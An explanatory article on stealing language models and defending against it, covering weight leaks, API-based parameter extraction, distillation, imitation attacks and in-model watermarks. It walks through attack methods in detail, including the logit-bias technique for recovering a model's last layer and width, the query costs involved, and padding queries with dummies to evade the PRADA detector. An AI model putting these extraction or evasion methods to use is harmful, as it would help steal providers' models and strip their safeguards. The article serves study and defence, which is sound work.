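# Defending large language models against theft by parameter encryption, watermarking, ensembling and distillation

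## How a language model can be stolen, and what a defence can aim at

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It also depends on the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers. Anyone who has both can run the model. The parameters are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

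A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, roughly four for every three English words. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the calculation of these probabilities as softmax(W·g(p)). The text so far is p, nearly all of the model is g, and W is the last layer, a table of parameters that converts a few thousand internal numbers into a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

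Most customers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send queries and receive answers while the parameters stay on the provider's servers. Some APIs return only text, while others also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Many companies that sell a model made it by fine-tuning a published base model, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples from their own industry. Their secret is the difference between the fine-tuned parameters and the published ones.

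### Routes of theft

Copying the parameter file is the most complete theft. RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and only two involve inferring the model from its answers. Many of the others are familiar from other kinds of espionage, such as using stolen passwords, bribing employees, exploiting unpatched software, or finding a forgotten backup or training checkpoint. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Leading models have already leaked once or twice, depending on how one counts, and nobody can recall a file once it is circulating. RAND pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

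A company that installs its model on phones or other devices in a sense hands the file to every user. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) singles out such devices because an attacker may have physical access to them. Wherever the thief gets the file, the copy gives the same answers as the original. The provider can no longer monitor or limit its use, and the thief can fine-tune it. To run the copy, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture, which RAND notes the structure of the weights may reveal.

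An attacker might also infer a model's parameters through the API. Each answer carries a little information about the parameters that produced it, so an attacker with enough answers might be able to calculate them. RAND's experts ranged from calling this very easy to calling it obviously infeasible, perhaps partly because they defined success differently. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why queries can never reveal the exact parameters of many common networks. Doubling all the weights leading into one unit of such a network and halving those leading out leaves every answer unchanged, as does reordering the units. An attacker can therefore recover, at most, a network that behaves identically.

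Even that can be out of reach. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker has to chance on one of the few inputs that give another output. By their formula, a two-layer network only 30 units wide, whose inputs take 256 possible values each, can require on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. They designed these networks to be hard to extract, and real models reveal more. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer W of two OpenAI models, up to an ambiguity of the same general kind, for under $20. Such an attack gives the thief only one layer and the model's internal width. Zhao and colleagues judge that complete recovery remains impractical for models with billions of parameters.

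The remaining route, distillation, does not require access to the parameters. An attacker writes a large number of prompts, collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. The original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The student is often smaller and may have a different architecture, but it can do many of the same things. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that copiers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but make similar ones to sell at a lower price, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation.

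Computer scientists usually use "model extraction" for both query-based routes, while RAND uses it only for inferring parameters and lists distillation separately.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to get the accuracy of a large network, or of an ensemble, from a model small enough to deploy. They observed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but many times the chance it gives to a carrot. A smaller "student" network trained on the original "teacher" network's probabilities learns which classes the teacher treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

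The trouble is that a confident teacher puts almost all its probability on one answer, and the informative remainder is too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. If the teacher's logits are v₁, v₂ and so on, its probabilities become

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the normal softmax. A higher T flattens the distribution. The student receives the same input, and the same formula turns its own logits z into probabilities q. A loss function then measures how far q lies from p, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

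KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues used the closely related cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing either trains the student in the same way. Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on each input in turn. Afterwards the student runs at T = 1.

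This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The student below already favours the right answer, but it gives "Sydney" no higher probability than "banana", although Sydney is the more sensible mistake.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 98.17% | 66.5% | 8 | 99.51% | 69.1% |
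| Sydney | 4 | 1.80% | 24.5% | 2 | 0.25% | 15.4% |
| banana | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% | 2 | 0.25% | 15.4% |

The divergence is 0.022 at T = 1 and 0.039 at T = 4. The push that training gives to each of the student's logits, (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, is more informative. At T = 1 the push on "Sydney" has a size of 0.016 and the push on "banana" only 0.002, although both logits are wrong by exactly two. At T = 4 the sizes are 0.023 and 0.016, so the student corrects both mistakes at similar speeds. Hinton and colleagues show that, in the limit of high temperature, the method amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly.

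These gradients shrink roughly as 1/T², so the usual recipe multiplies the distillation loss by T², here 16. The correction matters when the student also trains on known correct answers at T = 1, because otherwise changing the temperature would change the balance between the two losses.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training to match a larger network at T = 20. The larger network made 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised one parameter that had settled too low, though they chose the new value using the test set, which inflates the result somewhat. The student had learned something about the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3"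 for images of other digits. Refusing to demonstrate an ability may therefore not protect it, at least where the API reveals full probabilities.

Text alone reveals much less per query than token probabilities do. If the provider samples each answer at T = 1, the teacher in the example writes "Canberra" about 98 times in 100 and "banana" about once in 3,000. An attacker who sees only the words would need thousands of repeated queries to estimate the probabilities that a single list would show. Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the extraction risk, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

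Distilling a language model through an API therefore usually means ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. For each token the teacher wrote, training raises the probability q that the student gives it by minimising the loss −ln q. This works better than the example suggests, because a long answer contains many tokens. Libon and colleagues describe reasoning traces, the intermediate working that some models write before a final answer, as an especially rich source, since the student can learn from them how to break a problem into steps. Training on text also works when the two models have different vocabularies, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary or some way of translating between them.

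### Capability and fidelity

A student can resemble its teacher in capability, which is how well it solves tasks, or in fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's, including the mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues, who call capability "accuracy", point out that the two conflict whenever the teacher is imperfect, because a faithful copy should repeat an error that a capable one should correct. They add that a thief who wants a cheap product aims for capability, while someone studying a model in order to attack it later aims for fidelity, because an input that fools a close copy is more likely to fool the original.

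Language models show the same split. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six extraction methods against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with 1,000 queries each and a student of 8 billion. They measured capability as average accuracy on six sets of test questions, and fidelity with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A method called Model Leeching reached 61.05% accuracy, almost level with the best result of 61.12%, yet had by far the lowest fidelity, 0.073. The most faithful method scored 0.349 and was two points less accurate. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the training material: Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answer and throws away the wording around it. (The student was a competent published model before it saw a single stolen answer, so the accuracy figures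 do not measure what it took from the teacher.)

A defender cannot treat similar scores as proof that two models are related. A student model can also pick up an ability while losing the style that might have revealed its source.

### What a defence can aim at

Distillation involves the same computation whether or not the model's owner permits it, so a provider cannot treat the technique itself as hostile. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic says in the same announcement that accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies also accepts distillation as legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

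Some defences also use distillation. *MISLEADER* (2025) distils the protected model into several students and answers public queries with the average of their probabilities instead of the original model's output. Part of the students' training loss rewards agreement with the original on normal inputs, and another part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise agreement with a simulated thief's copy on the kinds of inputs an attacker might send.

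Defences differ most in what they try to achieve. Some try to prevent copying, so that the thief never obtains a usable file. A provider that has to answer strangers' queries may instead try to make the copy worse, by giving answers that are useful to customers but are poor training data for another model. Other defences aim to trace the copy if the theft succeeds. Watermarks, for example, are signals that the provider hides in a model or its outputs and can later test for with a secret key. Bo Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) describes them as a way to detect distillation, not prevent it. Their value depends on what the owner can do with proof of copying.

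Making theft more expensive is the least ambitious aim and perhaps the most common in practice. Providers do this by limiting query rates and closing suspicious accounts. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google also changed their APIs in ways that made it harder or more expensive to repeat. Libon and colleagues separate two quantities that a defender can try to raise: the number of queries and the number of different useful prompts an attacker needs. Good prompts are expensive to produce, whereas repeating one costs only another call. Libon and colleagues treat everything the attacker does afterwards on its own computers as free, because the provider cannot control it.

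A defence can achieve one aim and fail at another. For example, a watermark can identify a student model without reducing its ability, which is why Liu and colleagues do not combine their measurements into an overall score. The techniques also defend against different routes of theft. Encrypting the parameter file does nothing against distillation, because the distiller never accesses the file.

| Technique | What the defender does | Route it targets | Main aim |
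|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter encryption | Keeps the file unreadable in storage and, in stronger forms, while the model runs | Copying the file from a server or device | Prevent copying |
| Watermark in the model | Plants a secret signal in the parameters or behaviour | Copying the file | Trace the copy |
| Watermark in the text | Plants a signal in the answers that a student may absorb | Distillation without permission | Trace the copy |
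| Ensemble | Lets several models answer together or share out the queries | Inferring parameters; distillation without permission | Make the copy worse; raise the cost |
| Distilled stand-in | Lets a student of the original answer the public | Inferring parameters; distillation without permission | Make the copy worse |

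## How extraction attacks reached language models, 2016–2025

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML were selling machine learning as a cloud service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and other people could query the model through an API, sometimes for a fee. The business depended on the belief that a model stays secret as long as nobody can download it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker could copy some of these models exactly with a few dozen queries.

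### Solving for the parameters

The easiest target was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

The services returned p itself, to many decimal places, as a measure of confidence. That gave away a lot, because anyone can run the formula backwards:

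ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂ and can work out the left-hand side from the answer. Each query therefore yields a linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b, and three queries settle the matter. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on two features:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
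| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1, and the model has no other parameters. Extracting a model of this kind with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for their test datasets, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

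Each confidence score from a neural network gives a nonlinear equation in the network's parameters, and an attacker can search for values that fit all the scores. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained themselves on Amazon's live service. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy one that recognised handwritten digits, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried.

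The obvious countermeasure was to return only the predicted label. Attackers could still build copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These attacks need more queries as the number of parameters grows, so nobody could expect them to recover a large language model's parameters. Most later attacks instead trained a copy on the victim model's answers.

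### The belief that attackers' queries look unusual

Early attackers had little realistic data, so they often altered a few genuine examples by fixed amounts to produce thousands of queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector based on the expectation that such queries would be distributed differently from those of honest customers.

For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. The distances between honest queries should roughly follow a bell curve, while those between artificially spaced queries cluster at a few values. After about 100 queries, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to score, from 0 to 1, how well the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

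On a model that read handwritten digits, PRADA detected three attacks after 120 to 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. Detection was harder for a model that read traffic signs. One attack altered its images in such large steps that the spacing between them looked natural. A stricter threshold caught it, but also raised many false alarms when an honest customer sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a moving car would. An attacker who knew about the detector could also hide useful queries among dummies. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 useful queries to the digit model would take at least 14,274 dummies in one attack, so evading PRADA would still require the attacker to send many more queries.

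Detectors such as PRADA could miss attacks because they relied on an assumption about what attackers send. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a way to generate query images from scratch and reports that PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 checked. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) studied thieves who sent real photographs from public collections. Their own detector recognised up to 99% of these queries, because the photographs differed from the victim's training images. But they concluded that no existing detector, including theirs, applied if the thief had the same kind of pictures as the victim. According to *D-ADD* (2025), such defences still typically assume that honest queries closely match the training data, which is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier but a poor assumption for a general chatbot.

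### Copying language services

Attacks on language models began with unusual queries. Many developers were then fine-tuning BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied a thief who also starts from BERT but has no data for the task.

The researchers sent the victim model strings of random words. If the model was built to find answers in a passage, they made up a passage of random words and formed a "question" from the same words, with a word such as "what" at the start and a question mark at the end. They then fine-tuned their own BERT on the answers. A second version of the attack used text from Wikipedia, but the questions were still nonsense. The researchers had built the victim models themselves, so the costs below are estimates from Google's price list.

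| Task | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (accuracy) | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |

With ten times as many queries, training on random words produced a copy of the question-answering service that scored 85.8. The same method failed altogether on a fourth task, answering yes-or-no questions.

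The attack worked largely because the thief's model already had a good representation of English. When Krishna and colleagues trained a network without BERT's pretraining on the same Wikipedia queries and answers, it scored only 58.9 on the question-answering task, compared with about 79 when trained on real questions. XLNet, a stronger published model than BERT, produced a better copy (89.2) from the same BERT answers. Withholding the probabilities, which had greatly slowed some of the 2016 attacks, now made almost no difference. A sentiment copy trained on labels alone reached 91.3%, a tenth of a point below the one trained on probabilities.

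Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate nonsense queries from genuine ones, and it was right about 99% of the time. They recommended this defence only for tasks where real queries are hard to obtain, because a provider cannot reject every unexpected query from its customers.

An attacker copying a machine translation system can easily find real text to use as queries. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) had the commercial systems of Google, Bing and Systran translate about 4.5 million English sentences from a public research collection into German. They then trained their own models on the translated text alone, without the systems' output probabilities. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and the other two copies came equally close to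 their originals. Google's Nepali–English system scored 22.1 and its copy 22.0, while the best public system scored 15.1. The researchers estimated that the data for an English–German copy could cost as little as $10.

These copies performed well and also closely matched their victims' output. In controlled experiments, the BLEU score between a copy's translations and its victim's reached 70.5, compared with 62.1 between two models trained on identical data from different random starting points. Wallace and colleagues exploited this similarity by finding inputs that made their copies fail and trying them on the live services. When they changed 100°F to 102°F in a sentence pleading for help, Google's translation gave the temperature as 22°C. Between 12% and 23% of such targeted errors carried over to the commercial systems.

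They also tried an early form of output alteration, in which the provider chooses one of many acceptable translations to misdirect a copier's training. This lowered the provider's score by 0.8 BLEU points and the copier's by 1.8.

Translation services routinely receive English sentences, so the content of such a query gives no hint of theft. Chatbots further weakened PRADA's assumption that theft requires unusual queries, because almost any prompt is normal and users had published their own conversations in bulk. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assembled most of their training data from material that was already public, including about 50,000 conversations shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They didn't have to query OpenAI to get this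 material, so a query detector would have had nothing to examine.

### Stealing the last layer

Attackers could now copy a model's behaviour, but the parameters of a large language model still seemed safe behind an API. Earlier methods of recovering parameters worked on small, simple networks whose inputs an attacker could vary by tiny amounts, whereas a language model is much larger and accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues got around these obstacles in 2024 by starting with the model's output layer.

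The logits are W·g(p), where g(p) is a list of internal numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. W has one column for each internal number and one row for each token. The attack exploits the fact that there are far more tokens than internal numbers.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. The internal numbers are (3, 1) for prompt A, (1, 2) for prompt B and (5, 5) for prompt C. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

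| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| milk | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| soup | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Column C is column A plus twice column B. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit this pattern. Every further prompt will also give some mixture of A and B, because the model computes all four logits from only two internal numbers. The lists of logits therefore all lie on one plane in a four-dimensional space. The attacker counts the independent columns and finds two, which is the model's width.

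Columns A and B also reveal the last layer, but only after an unknown change. Side by side, they make a table with four rows and two columns, which equals W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix G. Multiplying by G preserves the relationships between tokens, so the row for "milk" in the stolen table (4, 3) is still the sum of the rows for "tea" and "coffee". More logits won't reveal G, because a model with W·G as its last layer and correspondingly adjusted internal numbers would give identical answers. The attacker has therefore recovered the layer "up to a linear transformation". *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that an attacker can narrow G down to rotations and reflections in many models, because a normalisation step places their internal numbers on a sphere.

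In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in a set of data by size. The sizes drop abruptly once the number of directions exceeds the model's true width. The method came within one of the correct width for five of six open models whose widths were public. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and further checks showed that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

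No commercial API they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" of up to 100 to tokens of their choice in order to steer the output. Together these were enough. A large bias B lifts an unlikely token i into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with the token R that would normally have come first. If y stands for a log-probability and z for an original logit,

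zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both log-probabilities, so it cancels. Each query reveals four logits relative to R, so recovering every logit for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries. Finding the width takes fewer queries because it requires the logits of only slightly more tokens than the width.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
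|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the layer only from ada and babbage, and afterwards deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which gives a clue to their total size. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently discovered the same leak and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. They also showed that the leak can help a model's owner, because a single full list of outputs is enough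 to identify which model produced it.

OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs along the lines that Carlini and colleagues had suggested, which included refusing any query that combines logit bias with log-probabilities, replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, and adding noise to the logits. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the token just becomes the model's first choice, then infer its logit from the bias required. The best version of this attack was still feasible, though it took 3.7 queries per logit instead of a quarter of a query. Removing logit bias altogether stops these attacks, but it also takes the feature away from customers who use it to control what the model writes.

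The parameters below the last layer stayed secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers, because those layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* takes a first look one layer down, but recovers only the size of a bottleneck there, not the parameters. Carlini and colleagues said that learning the last layer had no immediate practical consequences, and left open whether such attacks threaten a provider more than distillation does.

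### Style or ability

People disagreed about how much distillation threatened providers. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small published models on ChatGPT's answers and released the results, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry took such claims to mean that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

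To check this, Gudibande and colleagues trained student models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of the public ChatGPT material described above. The students looked excellent at first. Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing which model had written them rated about 70% of the best student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 20 points to 15 after training on the ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT itself scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%.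 ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time on a second attempt. One student explained a machine-learning algorithm in a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong. The crowd workers, who were not experts, had apparently judged answers by their presentation.

In the same experiments, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked when they concentrated the examples on one task instead of spreading them thinly over everything ChatGPT could do. After they trained LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They argued that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them, which fits what Krishna and colleagues had found with BERT. They saw the greatest danger for companies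 that build on a published base model and rely on secret fine-tuning data, because a rival can start from the same base.

The students also became less toxic because they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT did. A student can learn refusals only if the copier leaves them in the training data, so this finding is compatible with Anthropic's warning, mentioned earlier, that a teacher's safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation.

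The ChatGPT material consisted of finished answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. DeepSeek had trained an early version, R1-Zero, by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems many times and rewarding correct final answers. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches.

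DeepSeek then used R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to prepare about 800,000 training examples. It fine-tuned six published Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these examples. These student models went through the examples two or three times and had no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that they reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *AraReasoner* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on several standard tests. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses five of the students in its experiments.

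This is good evidence that a student can acquire ability from a teacher's text. It is weaker evidence about the traces, because DeepSeek's comparison does not separate the effect of the traces from the effects of which examples were chosen and how many there were. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 800 million tokens, over five times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek also had advantages that a thief might lack, such as unlimited access to the teacher and its complete traces.

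The result is also broadly consistent with the 2023 findings. DeepSeek focused on the kinds of problems it wanted the students to solve and started from capable base models, conditions under which imitation had worked before. But the focused training now covered step-by-step reasoning, which is useful for many kinds of questions, so showing customers a model's full working had become much riskier than showing them its answers.

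## Marks and fingerprints inside the model, 2017–2026

Someone who has copied a parameter file can rename it, fine-tune it and release it as original work. The owner then has to show where it came from. An exact comparison of the two files cannot show this, because even brief fine-tuning changes the parameters. Measuring how far the parameters have moved is also unreliable. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) compares Meta's LLaMA2 7B with other models of the same architecture. The weights of three unrelated models were 115 to 145 units from LLaMA2's. Most of the models fine-tuned from LLaMA2 were within 10 units, but one descendant, Llemma, was 189 units away, farther than any of the unrelated models.

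An owner therefore needs something that remains after heavy fine-tuning, either a mark the owner plants before release or a property the model already has.

### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The owner first draws a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies every weight wᵢ by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

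sⱼ = Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer has three weights, the secret rows are (1, 0.5, 1) and (−1, 2, 0), and the owner wants the message 11:

| | Weights | First sum | Second sum | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before marking | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.7 | 10 |
| After marking | (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 11 |

Adjusting the weights of a finished network in this way damages it. When Uchida and colleagues forced in a message of 256 bits, the classifier's error rate rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. They had more success writing the message during training, by adding a second term to the loss:

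E = E₀ + λE_R, where E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)]

E₀ is the ordinary loss, bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ is the sum sⱼ squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. E_R is large when the sums encode the wrong message, and λ, here 0.01, sets its weight. Many parameter settings of a large network work about equally well, so training can find one that also contains the message. The marked classifier had an error rate of 7.97%, no worse than the unmarked one.

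If the owner chose the message at random, an unrelated file would match all 256 bits about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. Fine-tuning flipped none of the bits. Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, flipped none until more than 65% of the layer's weights were gone, and only two at 80%, because small weights contribute little to the sums. Writing a second message over the first corrupted 31% of the bits in a small layer, but only 0.4% in a layer with four times as many usable values.

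Later attackers had more success against these marks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a thief can easily remove them by shifting the weights or retraining the network. The owner also needs the suspect's model file to read the message, and a thief who offers the model only through an API never has to hand that file over.

### Secret triggers

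Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, devised a mark that an owner can check by querying the model. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random secret label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour, and added these trigger pictures to the training data of an image classifier. The marked classifiers gave the secret label for all 100 triggers and were about as accurate on normal pictures as unmarked ones. An unmarked classifier with ten possible labels gave the secret label for 7 of the triggers, and one with a hundred possible labels did so for 1.

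A suspect's model needn't pass every trigger. Suppose an owner sends 20 triggers to a classifier with ten labels and gets 12 matches. Because the owner drew the secret labels at random, an innocent model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each, and should match about two. The probability that it matches 12 or more is

P = Σₖ₌₁₂²⁰ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. That is about one in 17 million. Five matches would be much weaker evidence, since an innocent model gets at least five 4.3% of the time. An owner who tested 1,000 innocent models and accused everyone with five matches would make about 43 false accusations.

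Triggers survived fine-tuning best when the owner included them from the start of training rather than adding them to a finished model. After Adi and colleagues retrained two marked classifiers to classify a different collection of pictures, 72% and 62% of the triggers still worked, but only when they put back the original output layer, which again requires the file. A thief who added their own triggers didn't remove the owner's, and further fine-tuning mostly erased the thief's.

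### Why a student loses the mark

A thief who trains a student on the model's ordinary answers usually gets an unmarked copy. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain this with a network small enough to write out. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner also teaches it to answer "yes" whenever x₂ is −1, a value that no customer would send. If R(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the following formula does both jobs, with "yes" for any total of zero or more:

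R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the task. When x₂ is −1 it simplifies to x₁, which is never negative, so the answer is always "yes". Jia and colleagues then trained a student on the network's answers to ordinary inputs, and it learned

0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

This is almost the same function for every input a customer would send. But when x₂ is −1, the total can't exceed −0.04, and the student answers "no". The ordinary answers contained no information about the trigger. Jia and colleagues saw a similar split in a network that read handwritten digits, where triggers activated fewer units than ordinary images did, and different ones.

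Their remedy was to make the network handle triggers and ordinary examples with the same units. They chose a target label for the triggers, for instance "9", and trained the network with the loss

L = L_task − κS

S measures how much the triggers and the real 9s mix inside the network. For each example, it compares the distances to other examples in the same group with the distances to all examples, and it rises as the two groups overlap. Subtracting S therefore rewards overlap, and κ controls how strongly. A student that learns to recognise real 9s should then also learn some of the response to the triggers.

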